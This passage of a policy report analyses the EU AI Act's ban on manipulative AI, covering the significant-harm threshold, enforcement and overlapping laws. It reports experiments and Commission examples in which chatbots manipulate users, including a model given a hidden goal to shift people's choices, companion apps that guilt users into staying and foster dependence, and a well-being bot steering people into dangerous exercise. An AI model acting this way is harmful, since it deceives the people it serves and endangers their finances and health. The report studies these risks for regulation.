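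Suicidal thoughts are clearly serious enough for the fourth condition. The authority must then connect them to the manipulation, and the company may point to a bereavement or earlier depression as the cause instead. Chat logs showing that the chatbot discouraged the user from seeing friends would help the authority. Evidence that the company had tested for dependence, limited long sessions and directed people in crisis to help would support the company.

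The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. One uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users emotionally dependent, encourage addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The other is also human-like, responds to emotions and makes users more engaged, but the Commission regards it as outside the ban because it does not manipulate them in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such as "unhealthy attachment and dependency". Human-like design and high engagement are therefore not enough to bring an app within the ban.

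The Commission leaves unclear whether dependence alone counts as significant harm. It describes dependence as a step towards harm in its first example, but mentions it alongside psychological and physical harm in its second. The answer could decide many cases, because dependence is much more common than suicide and easier to study.

### Dangerous exercise and giving up smoking

In another of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot meant to help people live healthily exploits users' vulnerabilities and steers them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions. The provider's good intentions make no difference. The ban applies even if most users would ignore the advice, because the Commission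 refers only to "certain users".

By contrast, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban. It uses a listed technique and changes behaviour, but the Commission considers the discomfort of quitting temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. The outcomes differ because of the harm, even though both products are meant to improve health and the stop-smoking chatbot's method is more covert.

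The reasoning about smoking goes further than necessary, since it is enough to say that temporary discomfort is not significant harm. The article does not require authorities to weigh harm against benefit, and a provider could misuse such a test to defend serious injuries to a few users by citing benefits to many.

### What experiments can prove

Randomised experiments are well suited to testing whether a technique distorted behaviour. If researchers assign people to groups at random, a sufficiently clear difference between the groups' later choices shows the effect of the treatment. The comparison gives an estimate of what the treated group as a whole would otherwise have decided, but it does not identify which participants changed their minds because of the AI.

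De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps' farewell messages on 1,161 people, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The effect on time was large, at 1.02 standard deviations. Even the least effective manipulative reply, a plea not to abandon the chatbot, extended the average stay to 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The experiment isolates the effect of a single message unusually well, but an extra minute or so of conversation is not significant harm.

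The largest trial, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of changing participants' views on public policy, investments or food supplements. They told it to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive anyone in a second. A third group read cards that argued for one side.

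The effect was greatest in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds. Among those who initially preferred the fund the model wasn't promoting, 65% switched to the promoted fund when the model had instructions to manipulate, 62% when it had only the hidden goal, and 35% after reading the cards. The odds of switching were 3.44 times those in the card group with manipulative instructions and 3.05 times with only the hidden goal. In health, the odds were 1.42 times those in the card group with manipulative instructions, and there was no clear difference without them.

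The comparison between the two AI groups matters more for the ban than the comparison with the cards. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, yet the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. An authority with results like these would have good evidence that talking with the AI changed people's minds, but weak evidence that the forbidden technique caused the change.

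In a smaller trial, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose between one good option and three harmful ones in imaginary financial or emotional situations. Some consulted an assistant that tried to help them, and others consulted a manipulative one with a hidden aim. In the emotional situations, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial situations, the figure was about 60% with the manipulative assistant, and the paper gives two different figures for the helpful one, 28.3% and 35.8%. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. No group decided without an assistant, so part of the gap probably reflects the helpful assistant's good advice.

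None of these trials could ethically cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, discussing their own work in relation to Article 5, say they measured smaller effects for this reason. Proof that an AI system can push people into a bad imaginary investment makes real losses more plausible, but it does not show how many people would lose money or how much.

Longer trials have measured effects closer to the harm in the companion example. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer, meaning more likely to encourage a relationship with the user, and others colder. The warmer versions increased people's sadness at parting from the chatbot by 6 points on a 100-point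 scale. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more showed a pattern resembling dependence, in which they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

After four weeks, however, the warmer versions had made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. These results support an authority's case if dependence itself is significant harm, though a pattern in survey answers is weaker evidence than a clinical diagnosis. If the authority must show damage to health, the results support the provider's case. But the trial could not rule out rare but severe reactions. One that occurs in one user out of 10,000 would probably not appear among 2,028 people, yet it could affect many users of a popular app.

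Four weeks may also be too short to detect significant harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, though the analysis corrected for dropouts. The study also did not assign people to use the app, so some may have turned to it because their lives were already getting worse. An authority would have the strongest case if it combined randomised evidence of distortion with long-term data on health and records of people who came to serious harm.

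### Harm in small amounts

Critics object that a high threshold misses harm done in small amounts. Krook acknowledges that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental state through months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations.

Harm can also be spread thinly over many people. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises existing AI incident reporting systems for assessing each case separately. It cites OpenAI's figures from 2025, according to which about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their problems, but an authority that examined one conversation at a time could miss a pattern across all of them. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, by contrast, require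 firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

The European Commission answers both objections with its criteria for significant harm, which include cumulative effects and the number of people affected. It also recognises that psychological harm may build up unnoticed. These criteria work well for slow harm to one person. If a chatbot persuades someone to make hundreds of small payments until their savings are gone, the authority can consider the total loss.

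On the Commission's reading, the ban probably doesn't cover harm that is trivial for each person, however many people are affected, because "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". If a chatbot tricks a million people into wasting one euro each, the total is large, but nobody has suffered a significant loss. Scale can still add weight to a harm that is serious for the individual. However, the article refers to harm to a "group of persons", which would allow a court to add the losses together.

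## Who enforces the ban, and what do other EU laws already forbid?

Enforcement of the ban began on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after it started to apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), three kinds of authority share the work. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise other systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers systems that EU institutions use.

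The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), created this division but did not alter the ban itself. The AI Office supervises OpenAI because OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it. A national authority supervises a small firm that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model. A national authority also supervises a shop that uses ChatGPT to pressure its customers, because the Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider.

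### From complaint to decision

Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules may complain to a market surveillance authority. A consumer group or a competitor can therefore complain without being a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, since they can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint for three months.

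A national authority can request documents and test the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.

When the problem crosses a border, the national authority informs the Commission and the other member states. They have 30 days to object to its measure in Article 5 cases, instead of the usual three months. If nobody objects, the other countries must also restrict the system. If somebody does, the Commission decides within 60 days whether the measure was justified.

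Under its own procedure, the AI Office can open an investigation after a complaint or on its own initiative, enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain how its system works. It must send the company preliminary findings before it decides, and it can close a case by making the company's promises binding. A national authority that suspects a company under the Office's supervision can only ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

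The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. Data protection law has no such reduction, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. A small developer of companion apps therefore faces a higher maximum fine under data protection law than under the ban.

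The Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission noted in its May 2026 review of the prohibitions that the rules on enforcing them would apply only from August 2026. For the year in between, the Act provided for fines, but the EU procedures for investigating a case did not yet apply.

### Authorities and cases so far

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). The list shows which countries had notified a contact point, but gives little indication of whether an authority had the staff to investigate anything. In August the Commission was still calling on member states to designate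 authorities properly and give them adequate resources. It is unclear how many authorities were working by December 2026.

A search of English- and Danish-language news and websites in early December 2026 found no fine or court ruling under the ban, and no investigation known to concern it. The search did not include court databases, so it could have missed a national judgment.

The nearest thing to a case comes from Denmark, where the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. The inspections alone do not show that the agency applied the ban, because it also enforces the separate prohibition on emotion recognition at work, as its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* explains.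 The ban could apply to telemarketing software that manipulated customers, but software that analysed the emotions of staff would fall under the emotion recognition prohibition.

In the first reported use of its new powers, the Commission asked several developers of advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright in September 2026, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). These topics fall under other parts of the Act. A month later, Computerworld's *Her er de alvorlige AI-incidents* (2026) reported that two AI incidents could become the Act's first major test, which implies that it had not yet had one.

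Enforcement has lasted only four months, and the lack of cases does not mean there has been no suspicious conduct. The European Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents reported worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or came close enough to need further examination. That figure covers every prohibition in the article, and the Commission's examples of incidents that already fall under it involve biometric identification and emotion recognition, so the figure does not measure how common unlawful manipulation is.

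### The laws that overlap with the ban

Article 5(8) of the Act leaves other EU prohibitions in place, so the same conduct can break several laws. Most of these other prohibitions are easier to apply than the ban because they have no threshold of significant harm.

| Law | Who it protects | What an authority must show | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | Anyone | A listed technique, distorted behaviour, and significant harm or its reasonable likelihood | AI Office, national market surveillance authorities, European Data Protection Supervisor |
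| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers | An unfair practice likely to distort an economic decision | National consumer authorities and courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Users of online platforms | Interface design that deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free and informed decisions | National coordinators, and the Commission for very large platforms |
| Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9 | Audiences of audiovisual media | Subliminal techniques in advertising | National media regulators |
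| General Data Protection Regulation | People whose personal data a company uses | A breach of the data rules, such as a missing legal basis | National data protection authorities |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with AI systems or see their output | A missing notice, label or machine-readable mark | The same bodies as for the ban |

Of the other EU laws, consumer law overlaps most with the ban. It blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time. If a sales chatbot makes that false claim, a consumer authority does not have to show that it affected anyone's decision.

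Article 25 of the Digital Services Act resembles the ban, but it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It therefore applies to a fairly narrow set of practices, such as design that pushes platform users towards non-commercial choices.

The rule on subliminal advertising is the simplest because the media regulator needs to prove only that the technique was used. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes how the Guidelines link this rule to the ban, using the example of images flashed too briefly to notice during a video. The ban adds protection when the hidden message is not advertising or appears outside audiovisual media.

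Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell users that they are AI, and deployers to label deepfakes. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. Authorities can check for a missing notice in minutes, so they will probably resolve many cases of chatbots posing as humans under Article 50, without considering the ban.

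### Chatbots and the other laws in practice

The Italian data protection authority's case against Replika shows why authorities may prefer to use a law other than the AI Act. Replika is a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that, at the time of the order, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them adequately and had no working age check.

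The authority did not have to prove that Replika manipulated anyone, changed anyone's decisions or caused significant harm. But this route is limited, because a company can find a legal basis, rewrite its privacy notice and check ages, and still sell adults a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for logging off.

Consumer law has produced quicker and milder results. In April 2026, Italy's competition authority closed investigations into possible unfair practices by three AI companies after the companies agreed to transparency measures, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Ends AI Investigations After Firms Agree to User Transparency Measures* (2026).

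### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission placed under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, which applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), OpenAI has four months to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those to children and to users' physical and mental well-being.

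The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. This does not bring it under the rule on manipulative design in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms. However, OpenAI must now look for risks of manipulation in its own product and submit to independent audits. These duties may matter more than Article 25 would, because an authority that applies the AI Act's ban has to find the manipulation itself. The Commission has also shown that it will use the Digital Services Act against design that affects behaviour, telling TikTok to change features it considered addictive or face a heavy fine.

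The AI Office was already responsible for enforcing the ban against OpenAI, and the designation does not change that. But a case is now likely to start with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, which a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* makes the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. The same recital lets officials use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. If an audit suggested that ChatGPT was making users dependent, the AI Office might have to gather the evidence again under its own powers.

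### The new prohibitions on sexual imagery

The Digital Omnibus added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI-made child sexual abuse material.

The legislators needed new wording because the existing ban did not fit systems that produce fake nude images. The European Commission concluded in its review that these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. A woman shown in such an image may suffer severely, but nobody has distorted her decisions.

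The new rules cover a product and its output, and they include no test of distorted behaviour or significant harm. A provider breaks them if it intends its system to produce the material or fails to install adequate safeguards against foreseeable output of this kind. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The rule on adults excludes cartoonish depictions and edits that do not expose more of the body.

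A case under the new prohibitions is far easier to prove than one under the ban. An inspector can type in prompts, see whether the forbidden images appear and check what safeguards the provider has installed. Under the ban, the inspector would need evidence about what went on in users' minds and what happened to them later. The duty to install safeguards is also written into the article containing the new prohibitions, while for the ban it comes from the non-binding Guidelines.

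Legislators could copy this method for particular features. For instance, a rule against companion apps that plead with users not to leave would be about as easy to test as the rule on nude images. They could not simply copy it for manipulation in general, because the same sentence can be kind in one conversation and manipulative in another.

On the first day of the ban on AI "nudification" apps, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The announcement says people can enforce the new prohibitions directly in court, and the Guidelines say the same about the older ones. A victim of manipulation could therefore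 sue without waiting for an authority to act.

### Does the ban add much?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius still seem to be right that the ban adds little to consumer law when consumers lose money. An authority that can win under consumer law has little to gain from also trying to prove the significant harm the ban requires, except the prospect of a larger fine.

Defenders of the ban reply that it applies before a product is sold. A developer that supplies only other businesses may never deal with a consumer, but it breaks the ban as soon as it puts a prohibited system on the market. So does someone who sells software intended for scams, even if only the customers commit the fraud. This extends existing law, but nobody inspects products for manipulation before they go on sale, so in practice the extension depends on companies judging themselves.

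The ban also protects people who are not buying anything. If an employer's scheduling system manipulated drivers into working dangerously long shifts, consumer law would not help the drivers. Data protection law might, but only if the employer had mishandled their personal data.

The strongest case for the ban concerns harm to health, because consumer law deals with economic decisions and a chatbot that talks someone into self-harm may not be selling anything. A chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device and must meet strict requirements, but one marketed for "well-being" may avoid them. The European Commission found that most such self-help chatbots do not fit the AI Act's high-risk categories either, though the most harmful ones could fall under the ban or Article 5(1)(b). Otherwise, the Act mostly imposes disclosure duties on these products.

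The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law planned by the Commission, could narrow the ban's role further. The Commission intends it to cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text before it can become law. If the new law prohibits manipulative design without a harm threshold, consumer authorities will have even less reason to use the ban, but workers like the drivers will still need it.
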